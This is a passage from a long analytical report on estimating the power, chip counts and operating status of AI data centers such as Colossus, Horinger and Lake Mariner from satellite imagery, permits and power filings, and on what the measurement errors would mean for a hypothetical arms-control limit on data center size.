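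Estimating a site's power from its chip count is inexact. The first stage of Colossus had 100,000 H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts, for a total of 70 MW. Epoch AI's page for the site gives 139 MW once the rest of the equipment is included. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes an older method that multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to account for other hardware, which would give 127 MW before cooling. The organization's two methods differ by 9 percent even when the chip count isn't in dispute.

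Epoch AI usually has an estimate of a site's IT power and must infer which chips it uses from the owner's recent purchases. For a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own chips. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

The calculation for Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, shows how this works. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, puts its IT power at 210 MW and its chips at 125,600 seventh-generation TPUs. Working backward, each chip accounts for about 1,670 watts. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover everything else, so the chip itself must use about 960 watts:

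960 W × 1.74 ≈ 1,670 W

210,000,000 W ÷ 1,670 W ≈ 126,000 chips

Each of these chips does about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.33 times as many as an H100, so the site has the computing capacity of about 293,000 H100s. The factor of 1.74 comes from an Nvidia server, and the factor for Google's servers may be higher or lower.

An analyst who estimated the power correctly but assumed a different chip would get a very different estimate of computing capacity. The last column of the table shows how much computing capacity 100 MW of IT power would provide with each site's chips, according to Epoch AI's figures.

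| Site | IT power (MW) | Chips | H100e | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Wuhu (China) | 197 | Huawei Ascend, Nvidia H20 | 53,000 | 27,000 |
| Google, Omaha, building 1 | 79 | early Google TPUs | 40,000 | 51,000 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 139 | Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 72,000 |
| Meta, Aiken | 129 | Nvidia B300 | 147,000 | 114,000 |
| Lake Mariner | 210 | seventh-generation TPU | 293,000 | 140,000 |
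| Google, Omaha, building 5 (projected for 2028) | 79 | future Google chips | 401,000 | 508,000 |

The two Omaha buildings are the clearest comparison because Epoch AI gives both the same IT power. They would look much alike from above, but the later one would have ten times the computing capacity. Its capacity is only a projection, and construction had not begun when Epoch AI last checked. Buildings that are already running also differ in computing capacity. Google's third building, which Epoch AI thinks opened in June 2026, added 111,000 H100e with the same 79 MW.

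On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed that the site held about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new estimate includes 23,000 of those, chips of two other Huawei models, and 84,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On the same day, Epoch AI cut its figure for Horinger by about 9 percent.

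The estimated computing capacity of one of the few Chinese sites in the database fell by nearly half without any significant change in what a satellite could see. An American official who had cited 97,000 H100e on November 5 would have had to withdraw the number a day later. A Chinese official who knew the real figure could have watched this happen without learning anything about Washington's private estimate. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but an estimate that can fall by nearly half in a day is a poor basis for an accusation.

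Company announcements can be ambiguous about the number of chips. Nvidia's GB200 superchip contains two B200 chips, and its GB200 NVL72 server contains 72. A report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" might mean 50,000 B200s, 50,000 superchips (100,000 B200s), or in theory 50,000 servers. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean 50,000 individual B200s, and it checks other sources to confirm.

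Analysts can also assign real chips to the wrong building. Until April 2026, Epoch AI believed that Meta had installed 129,000 H100s in five ordinary data centers at its Prometheus site in Ohio, and that the first of the large tents there was for AI. An industry expert who knew the project said neither was true. Epoch AI then lowered its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, according to its *Changelog*. An expert on a comparable site in China would probably be taking a personal risk by talking to an American institute.

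Epoch AI's data on who owns which chips isn't fully separate from its data on buildings, which creates some risk of circular reasoning. Its figures for xAI's chips come from its study of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips come partly from its study of Amazon's data centers. If it used those chip totals to check its estimates for the same buildings, the two would agree even if both were wrong. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the chip data for such checks.

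### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, a year before Epoch AI's database appeared, Heim and Pilz doubted that images could reveal the number of chips, their type or their power use. There is now fairly good evidence that images can reveal power use. Estimates uncertain by a factor of 1.4 are imprecise, but they're good enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one, and several methods gave roughly the same result at Abilene. The doubts about chips are better supported. Epoch AI itself identifies the type mainly from purchase records, and the Wuhu revision shows how much depends on those records. From an image alone, an analyst couldn't tell which row of the table above applies.

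In its reply, the Federation concedes most of this. It calls current methods for estimating energy use "broad and exploratory" and says that analysts should treat the results as approximations of capacity and check them against other sources. It also suggests using satellite images taken before the roof goes on, when the layout of the foundations may show where the rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) will stand. An analyst could then estimate how many racks the finished hall will hold. The Federation doesn't test this idea, and the number of racks wouldn't show which type of chip they hold.

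The disagreement is about the purpose of the estimate. Heim and Pilz asked whether images can be used to track the spread of computing power, which requires knowing the type of chip. The Federation asked whether images can be used to check claims about a site, as they were when Musk announced his gigawatt. An arms control agreement would need this second kind of check, and governments would first have to agree to declare something that is visible in images.

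### Which site reached a gigawatt first

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both study satellite images, but they have given different answers about which data center would be the first to reach a gigawatt. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* presented that site as the first gigawatt data center. In November of that year, Epoch AI forecast that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to pass 1 GW of total facility power, in January 2026. It expected Colossus 2 to follow in February, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July.

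Around the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis published a ranking of the ten largest AI data centers. It put Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared this ranking with Epoch AI's list.

Most of the gap seems to come from definitions. SemiAnalysis ranks groups of campuses linked by fast networks to train a single model, so its Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa. It also counts buildings that do ordinary cloud work. It estimates that Google's Columbus sites have more than 1 GW of capacity, about half of it for AI. Epoch AI counts only AI hardware and draws its sites more tightly. Its *Google New Albany* gives 333 MW of IT power in September 2026 for Google's site in the main part of the Columbus cluster. Comparing that figure with SemiAnalysis's 500 MW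 would require knowing exactly which buildings each included, and SemiAnalysis sells that information.

A site's classification as a gigawatt data center also depends on whether the threshold refers to total facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's forecast for New Carlisle was of total facility power. Its estimate of the site's IT power didn't pass 1 GW until October 19, 2026, when it rose from 910 to 1,037 MW. A government that had promised not to build a gigawatt data center could have cited IT power to argue, for most of 2026, that New Carlisle was below the limit.

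By Epoch AI's estimates, New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 or Abilene but less computing capacity than either. The estimates were 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e at New Carlisle in October, 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2 in August, and 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e at Abilene in November.

Even if two rival governments settled the boundary, the unit and the kind of equipment in advance, the measurement error would remain.

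### What the error means for a 100 MW limit

Suppose two states agree to limit each AI data center to 100 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI publishes an estimate of 130 MW for one site. Dividing that estimate by 1.4 gives about 93 MW, so the site could be within the limit. The owner's government could say so without disputing the image or the method.

Epoch AI gives the 80 percent figure but doesn't say how the errors are distributed. A simple assumption is that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 10 percent chance that an estimate is more than 1.4 times too high and the same chance that it is more than 1.4 times too low. With no other information, an estimate of 130 MW then leaves about a one in six chance that the true figure is below 100 MW.

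The states would do better to agree on how high an estimate must be to count as suspicious. The table shows the chance that a site of a given true size would produce an estimate above 140 MW or above 200 MW, under the same assumption.

| True IT power (MW) | Chance of an estimate above 140 MW | Chance of an estimate above 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.4% | almost none |
| 100 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 28% | 3% |
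| 150 | 60% | 14% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 94% |

With the alarm threshold at 140 MW, a site exactly at the limit has a 10 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and a site 50 percent over the limit has a 60 percent chance of being detected. These rates happen to match the ones invented for the earlier example of two states and one public report, in which false alarms limited the value of the agreement to at most 2.8 out of 3.

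Moving the line to 200 MW cuts false alarms much faster than it cuts detections. For the same 150 MW site, the formula 3 − f ÷ (d − f) now gives about 2.97. The punishment would have to be far heavier, because cheating would go undetected six times out of seven, but the states would rarely have to carry it out. However, sites between 100 and 150 MW would be fairly safe from detection, so the effective limit would be looser than the written one. Negotiators might therefore set the written limit below the level that worries them.

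More sites mean more false alarms. If a country had ten data centers at exactly 100 MW and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one estimate above 140 MW would be about 65 percent. An honest government could avoid most false alarms by building well under the limit. A 70 MW site has only a 0.4 percent chance of being estimated above 140 MW.

The game theory model assumes an independent signal in every period, which fits these estimates badly. Most of the error comes from things that stay the same, such as the efficiency of a particular chiller, the number of spares and the way the operator runs the fans. If Epoch AI overestimates a site this year, a new image next year will show the same fans, and the same formula will give the same wrong number. Repeated imaging would therefore leave an honest owner under suspicion indefinitely and never catch a cheat whose equipment happened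 to look small. Identical buildings have the same problem, since eight estimates of one design all share the same error. To reduce the error, the states would need a different kind of evidence about the same site, such as an electricity bill.

The two sides might prefer to limit computing capacity, which is what they care about, but that would be much harder to check from satellite images. Providing 100,000 H100e would take about 72 MW of IT power with the chips at Lake Mariner and about 370 MW with those now estimated to be at Wuhu. A limit in megawatts is easier to verify but treats the two sides unequally, because 100 MW of the newest American chips does several times as much computing as 100 MW of the Chinese mix. Beijing would therefore have good reason to object to a power limit even if it trusted the images.

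## Telling whether a site is under construction, running or stopped

A count of cooling units shows how much power a building could use once it is full of computers and running. Two states with an agreement would also want to know when it reached that point. Analysts can follow construction quite closely in satellite images, but it's harder to tell whether the computers in a finished building have started, and harder still to confirm that they have stopped.

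### From cleared land to a working building

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of construction in order: clearing the site, planning the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding (the outer walls), cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the building's systems before it opens. It gives a range of 18 to 30 months for the whole process, from concept to opening. Dated images of a few sites give a rough idea of how long each stage takes. The month counts for Khazna's site at Ajman start from October 2024, when the builders broke ground.

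| Stage | What an image shows | Timing at a dated site |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare earth, fences, storage units | Ajman: fenced yards five months before ground-breaking |
| Foundations | Dark base layer, then pale concrete | Ajman: still in progress after seven months |
| Steel frame | Thin metal lines above the slab | Ajman: nearly complete after ten months |
| Roof | Large, often pale rectangle | Ajman: well advanced after thirteen months |
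| Cooling equipment | Rows of units with fans | Colossus 2: about 200 MW in under six months |
| Servers and commissioning | Almost nothing | Horinger: Epoch AI assumes three months |

For the foundations and steel at Ajman, the Federation relied on Google Earth, whose images are sharper than Sentinel-2's.

Construction times for whole projects vary widely. Sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that the energy company Envision built the first 120 MW of a campus in Ulanqab, another part of Inner Mongolia, in less than a year.

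Colossus 2 progressed faster because xAI skipped most of the stages. It bought an existing warehouse in Memphis on March 7, 2025, so observers would not have seen bare earth or new steel there. Musk posted a picture of racks in July, and by August 22 SemiAnalysis could count 119 chillers outside. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and its partners took 15 months to get as far.

An analyst who checked a known site every six months would see an ordinary project three to five times during construction, but could miss the entire conversion of a warehouse. The interval between images has to be less than the minimum time needed to bring a site into operation, which currently seems to be under six months.

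### Steel at Ajman

On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced a data center in Ajman, planned to have 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. It shows the outline of the perimeter and a dark brown line inside it, which a sharper image from November showed to be the start of a paved road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and largely bare ground in the eastern part of the site.

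An image taken 18 days before a claim can't fully refute it, because work continues in the meantime. The Federation used later images to settle the question. Those from May 28 and June 10 showed the dark base layer newly covered, probably with concrete. By August 22 the thin metal frame was nearing completion, although the eastern end of the building still had none. Khazna's claim, read naturally, was at least four months early.

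The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna's terms "broken ground" and "initial project phase" have no fixed definitions either. In October, the company promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it promised the "initial project phase" for December 2026. December 2026 is 26 months after the ground-breaking, which is within the normal range, and the images are consistent with that date.

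All the images in this case were free, so anyone, including Khazna, can repeat the comparison. Satellite images are well suited to testing dated claims about the outside of a building, and this case is a good example. It also shows that a government that announced progress before its builders had made it would have trouble hiding this for more than a few months, though one case can't show how often companies exaggerate.

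### Fans and vapor at Horinger

Builders began clearing land for all three zones of Huawei's Horinger campus on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. By February 2025 the first building was structurally complete. Epoch AI has since tracked the site through successive images and publishes the reason for each change in its estimate.

| Building | Last listed image before it was running | First image with signs of operation | Signs | Site total afterward (MW) |
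|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 24, 2025 | June 11, 2025 | Fan artifacts | 42 |
| 4 | March 5, 2026 | May 12, 2026 | Fan artifacts, parked cars | 87 |
| 5 | May 12, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | Fan artifacts | 170 |
| 2 | August 18, 2026 | None yet | Expected in December 2026 | 216 |

The fan artifacts are patches of color on the cooling towers' fans. Many imaging satellites record each color separately, a fraction of a second apart. If a fan blade moves in between, it appears in a different place in each color, leaving colored "ghosts" where a still fan would look gray. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a shorter version of Epoch AI's report, Cottier and Bye (2026) treat the ghosts as evidence that the fans are turning.

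The second clue is water vapor. In the image of March 5, 2026, a white plume seems to hang over some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 also had cooling towers, but no plume, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. The comparison is persuasive because both buildings had the same weather. Plumes are easiest to see in cold air, while fans work hardest in warm weather, so the two signs are useful in different seasons.

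Cottier and Bye also require a building to look finished from outside, with its cooling, generators and car parks in place and no construction going on. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since Building 2 more or less meets it and has shown no sign of operation.

Cars are weaker evidence. The Federation says that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. Epoch AI uses them only alongside the fans, at Building 4 and at a Meta data center in Utah, where Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls the combination "strong evidence" that two buildings are running. That seems fair for the fans. But engineers also run fans during commissioning, so a ghost shows that the cooling is on, not whether it is removing heat from working computers or from a test.

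Start dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of the Horinger campus. It adds a building's power to the total on the date of the first image that shows signs of operation, but the building could have started at any time since the previous image. That window is 107 days for Building 1, 68 days for Building 4 and 98 days for Building 5. Building 5 matters most because it accounts for 83 of the site's 170 MW. Adding it almost doubled Horinger's estimated capacity in the summer of 2026, but outside observers can't tell in which month it started.

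### How full the buildings are

The figure of 170 MW also includes a correction that doesn't come from an image. Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that the four AI buildings have 286 MW of IT power capacity. Epoch AI's page for the site gives 216 MW for the same four buildings once Building 2 opens. The difference is an allowance for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus:

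286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The three buildings now running have enough cooling for about 224 MW of computers (170 MW ÷ 0.76). Under a 200 MW limit, they would exceed the limit if judged by their cooling equipment, but not if judged by the estimated 170 MW of computers inside. Epoch AI's 0.76 allowance for partly filled halls is sensible, but it is a district average that may be wrong for Huawei's halls, and a government could dispute the total on that basis. According to Xataka, Epoch AI also compared its estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Those capacities show what Huawei prepared for, but not how many racks are full.

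Uncertainty about the chips widens the range again. Cottier and Bye's central estimate is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Their main conclusion holds across this interval, because even 141,000 H100e would be only about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. But the interval would not support a claim that Horinger had passed 100,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's forecasts for the site are less precise than they look. It lists December 22, 2026, for Building 2. According to a local government notice, the building completed an "acceptance filing" around September 23, and Epoch AI added three months for installing servers. For Building 6, still under construction, it lists February 17, 2028. That date is an average of two estimates, one based on Huawei's buildings at Horinger, which take about two years from the start of the shell, and the other on its Wuhu campus,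 where they take an estimated 550 days. The two estimates are about six months apart.

### Finished, running and busy

Satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity. A new roof will show in an image from any later day, but a turning fan will show only if a satellite passes in clear weather while it is running. The Federation gives two more reasons. Construction changes large areas of ground, while little changes outside a finished data center. Old images are also easier to obtain than new ones, and they can help establish when a building went up but not what is happening inside it this week.

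It is even harder to tell how heavily a building is being used, because the ghost image of a fan doesn't show its speed, and operators can run all the fans slowly or a few of them fast.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's data center capacity is in use. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) introduce a SemiAnalysis model that covers more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total of over 24 GW. They say that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15 and that reports keep describing high vacancy, but they regard the belief that "China is empty" as a lazy assumption. Photographs of finished roofs can't settle whether the buildings are in use.

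Three American cases suggest that written sources are unreliable here too. They come from SynMax, a data company that sells construction tracking and thermal drone flights, so they are a vendor's findings:

1. At Red Oak, Texas, an industry listing had a 52 MW unit as under construction, due to start on February 28, 2026. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) reports that a thermal drone found it running on January 21.
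2. At Vineland, New Jersey, the error went the other way. The listed status of a 50 MW unit was operational since October 2025. A drone visited on March 9, 2026, and SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the building looked finished but gave off no heat consistent with operation. A neighboring unit, also listed as operational, was in the early stages of construction.
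3. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that its first Fairwater facility in Wisconsin was fully operational. Weeks later, the industry database IIR Energy still had two of its halls as under construction. A thermal drone flew over one of them, and SynMax (2026) judged from the patchy warmth of its cooling equipment that it was running under partial or increasing load.

All three statements about the Fairwater hall are defensible. A building can be fully operational, in that everything works, while half its cooling is idle, and a listing can be out of date without anyone having lied. Two governments would need to settle which of these conditions their agreement covered before they could interpret a dated image of the site the same way.

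### Heat

Drones are cheap, and SynMax charges $1,000 for a visit, but at Horinger only a thermal satellite could do the same job.

SatVu, a British company, launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 meters wide, so more than 800 fit inside one Landsat thermal pixel. That should be enough to tell a warm row of chillers from a cold one, but not to separate the small fans on top. The Federation expects heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations to probably be visible at this resolution, and lists detecting it as a topic for future research.

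In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a January post aimed at investors, SatVu says that its thermal images can reveal the moment a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement, and show when only part of a campus is drawing power. It also offers oversight "24/7, regardless of weather." Thermal cameras do work at night, but thick cloud blocks them, and a single satellite can't watch anything continuously. SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023, and the company had no working satellite in orbit when it published the post.

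SatVu's main example is a thermal image of a Texas bitcoin mine, the largest in the United States according to Space.com's article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image shows which parts of the site were warm. This is an easy case because the mine was already known to be running. SatVu's post does not include an error rate.

In a proper test, someone without a product to sell would compare thermal images of data centers at several levels of load with their electricity meter readings. SynMax compares its readings with listings and announcements, which can reveal a disagreement but can't show which is right. The closest independent work on activity is the study that used a NASA instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant at Colossus 2, but its method applies only to sites that burn their own fuel.

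Thermal images will probably be good for showing whether a building is on but poor for showing how much power it is using. A thermal camera records the temperature of a surface. To convert that to power, an analyst needs to know how much air is moving over the surface, and wind and sunshine both affect the result. Cooling towers, which Horinger mainly relies on, make the estimate harder because they release much of their heat as vapor and stay cooler than dry chillers with the same load.

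### Radar

Radar is most useful for the earlier stages. It works through cloud and in darkness, so it can fill gaps in a series of photographs and narrow the period in which a frame or roof must have gone up. Analysts can also compare two radar images taken from the same position to find ground that vehicles or diggers disturbed in between, which could reveal that work has resumed on a supposedly idle site. Radar would add little about a finished building, because servers starting up inside don't change the shape of anything outdoors. The Federation lists radar, like thermal images, among the subjects that still need research for data centers.

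### Checking a promised pause

Analysts have already seen construction stop at an AI data center site, as it would if a government kept a promise to halt such building for a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes an image of Microsoft's Fairwater site and reports that construction of the second phase paused in January 2025. By June 2026, Microsoft was saying that a second facility was under construction there. The images could show that work had stopped, but not why or how long the pause would last.

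Work may also continue indoors after outdoor activity stops. In August 2026, the exterior of Building 2 at Horinger was finished, there was little construction activity, and no fans or vapor suggested that it was running. The building would have looked almost exactly the same if Huawei had promised to pause, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Huawei is filling it with servers. An outside analyst could truthfully report that nothing visible had changed between two dates, and a government could quote that report whether or not it was keeping a promise to pause.

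It is easier to detect that an owner has broken a promise to switch off a running site than to confirm that the promise has been kept. One clear image of ghosts on the fans, which indicate that they were moving, would contradict a claim that the whole site had shut down. The owner could still say that it was testing equipment or running ordinary services, and if it had promised only to stop training AI models, moving fans would not show that it had broken the promise. An image without ghosts is weak evidence that the promise is being kept, because the satellite may have passed on a cool day or during an hour when those fans were off.

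Repeated images help more here than with power estimates, because signs of activity vary from day to day. Suppose a clear image has a 50 percent chance of showing signs of operation if the site is running, and a 2 percent chance of seeming to show them if it isn't. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. If analysts took signs in any one of five independent images as evidence of operation, they would detect a running site 97 percent of the time and wrongly flag an idle one about 10 percent of the time. Requiring signs in at least two of the five would cut false alarms to about 0.4 percent and still detect a running site 81 percent of the time.

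The images would have to be independent of one another, and an owner who meant to cheat could prevent that by running the site at night, since most optical satellites pass in daylight at predictable times. Night-time thermal images would detect some of this activity if they turn out to work.

Governments that wanted a pause outsiders could check might do better to promise something visible, such as leaving finished halls without cooling equipment. Horinger's North Zone shows what that would look like. Its buildings are nearly identical to the others but have few or no cooling towers, and the equipment in the image that Cottier and Bye published had not changed for at least six months. They concluded that the buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. To break such a promise, a state would have to install rows of large machines outdoors. That took months at Colossus 2, and monthly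 images would probably show the first ones being installed. The method would fail for designs such as Amazon's, which have no obvious outdoor fans.

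## Checking images against permits, power filings and trade records

Analysts reading a new image of a data center usually repeat the error they made with the old one, because both show the same cooling fans. A permit, utility notice or sales record can expose mistakes that more images would not, because someone else wrote it for another purpose. It may also omit details an analyst needs, because that purpose determines what it includes.

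### Permits and plans

An American site's air permit application lists its diesel generators, which gives analysts another way to estimate the site's power. If an application lists 50 generators of 3 MW each, and they are meant to carry the whole site, total facility power is about 150 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, IT power is about 107 MW.

Backup capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to a site's peak load. Epoch AI finds that the two often match, but that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company training a model can save its progress and resume after a power cut, whereas a bank can't stop processing payments. An owner who wanted backup for only a third of a 450 MW site would apply for the same 50 generators as one who wanted full backup for a 150 MW site. Spare generators have the opposite effect, leading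 analysts to overestimate the load. A site with few generators also looks more like a cryptocurrency mine in the records and in overhead images.

Building permits and tax agreements show what an owner intends. Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources on future plans, but warns that sites can shrink, expand or fall behind schedule, as Microsoft's Fairwater site did when work on its second phase paused.

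Companies often announce what a planned data center will cost, which can be used to estimate its power. Epoch AI's model uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction, land and utility works. xAI is planning a $20 billion data center in Southaven, Mississippi. If the $20 billion covered all of these costs, it would buy about 530 MW. If it excluded servers and networks, the site could be nearly 1.7 GW. Announcements rarely make clear which costs they include.

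Sometimes construction starts without a permit. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that state regulators learned at a July 2026 meeting that an xAI subsidiary had already started work in Southaven, disturbing about 30 acres without the runoff permits Mississippi requires. Inspectors confirmed this the next day. Construction on the data center property seemed to have begun around the start of the year, and the property's last runoff permit had expired in 2023.

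For about six months, an analyst searching for a current permit would have found none. Satellite images were probably the better source, since thirty acres covers about 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The possible fines became public in October, when the company said in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that they could reach $6.1 million.

### Power requested and power drawn

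Utilities and grid operators publish how much power large customers have asked for. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large customers in 2024, many of them data centers. But a customer can cancel, build something smaller or take years to use the full amount. Developers may also ask several utilities for power while they choose a location, so adding up the requests can count one data center more than once.

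The records for the first Colossus site in Memphis would have misled an analyst in both directions. In July 2024 the city's utility published a picture of the site showing an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. By September, according to Epoch AI, the site had 139 MW of IT power, 17 times what the existing substation could supply. xAI was generating much of its own electricity with gas turbines, which don't appear in a utility's description of its grid.

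In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW, which the utility expected to deliver that fall. The requested total of 300 MW was therefore twice the grid supply at the time, and the 150 MW figure did not include power from the turbines.

### The turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists uses those turbines to show how images can reveal whether a company obeys its permits. In its account, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but an aerial photograph in the spring of 2025 showed 35, a "clear violation." After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

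The counts are sound, but other records contradict the account of the permits. In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department told a local newspaper that the turbines had no air permit, and the Daily Memphian's headline, *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024), gave the reason. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, gives a similar chronology. The center commissioned the flight and represents opponents of the turbines. It asked the county for any permits in August 2024, and the county found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and got it on July 2. The plane flew over between those dates, so xAI had no permit limit to exceed at the time.

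The legal question was whether xAI needed a permit for temporary turbines. Officials said an exemption let the company run them for up to 364 days without one, according to Fortune (2025). Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. xAI said it was complying with all applicable laws. The county later cited a federal exemption for "nonroad engines." The NAACP, the civil rights organization that appealed the permit, said that category typically covers things like construction equipment.

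Opponents also used pictures to check what officials said. After the mayor of Memphis claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running, the center commissioned aerial thermal images, which it says showed more than 30 in operation. The images came from one side in the dispute, but they were a much better check on his claim than another count of the turbines would have been.

The county's air pollution board heard the appeal in December 2025 and dismissed it six to one, the Memphis Flyer reported. The reason was "mootness," according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025), meaning the board thought there was no longer a live dispute. It did not rule on whether the 35 turbines had been legal.

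A month later the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its rules on turbine emissions. Its fact sheet, EPA (2026), includes an exemption for portable turbines that count as nonroad engines. This doesn't yet support the county, because the exemption won't be available until the agency adopts emission standards for such turbines (Trinity Consultants, *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*). The agency also wrote, in a passage the NAACP quoted, that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The opponents seem to have the stronger legal argument, but no ruling on the Memphis turbines has gone as far as the Federation's claim of a "clear violation".

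### Across the state line

The Federation concluded from the October 2025 image that xAI had changed its behavior. The image was accurate, but it covered only the Memphis site. By then, according to a lawsuit the NAACP filed in April 2026, xAI had spent more than two months installing turbines at a former power plant a few miles away in Southaven to supply Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator had accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary" and needed no air permit, so a search for permits would not have found them. The Southern Environmental Law Center dates the first public sign of them to November, when neighbors complained about the noise.

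| Date | Site | Temporary or permanent turbines counted | Air permit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | None, application for 15 pending |
| October 2025 | Memphis | 12 | 15 permanent turbines |
| April 2026 | Southaven | 27 | 41 permanent turbines, none of these 27 |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 59 | Same |
| October 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Same |

The April count for Southaven comes from the NAACP's complaint. The June count comes from Meyer (2026), *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*. Kym Meyer, the center's litigation director, writes that the US Justice Department did not dispute the figure of 59. The October count comes from Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Mississippi Today also reports that the state let the turbines run for up to 12 months and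 then gave some of them another five months.

The turbine count offers a rough check on Epoch AI's cooling estimate for Colossus 2. According to the complaint, the first 27 turbines total at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. At that average, all 69 could supply about 1,265 MW. Epoch AI estimates 946 MW of IT power in August, which comes to about 1,320 MW at its default peak PUE of 1.4. The two figures are within 5 percent of each other, but this is probably partly luck, since the later turbines may differ in size and the owner may not run every turbine it installs.

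The Justice Department had joined the lawsuit in June to get it dismissed, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security." District Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, but that ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had yet to rule on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines.

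Mississippi's regulator responded that it was not a party to the case or bound by the order, and that the ruling was not final. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld the separate permit for 41 permanent turbines in November.

Each turbine is about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs, or roughly 100 pixels in a 30-centimeter image. The turbines were easy to count, but the county, the state, a federal agency and a federal judge differed over what the count meant. Almost 19 months passed between the publication of the first aerial photographs and Brown's ruling, which concerned a different set of turbines. Washington and Beijing would have no judge to settle such a disagreement, so they would have to define exemptions as carefully as limits.

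### Counting chips at the source

Permits and power filings rarely identify the chips in a building. Analysts get that information from production and sales, which are relatively easy to follow because so few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, though Chinese companies have begun to make some too.

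Epoch AI uses memory to estimate how many AI chips Huawei can make. Its Epoch AI analysis of the company's prospects adds up four supplies for 2026:

1. 750,000 chips that use slower, more easily available memory.
2. 430,000 older chips that use stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025.
3. 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
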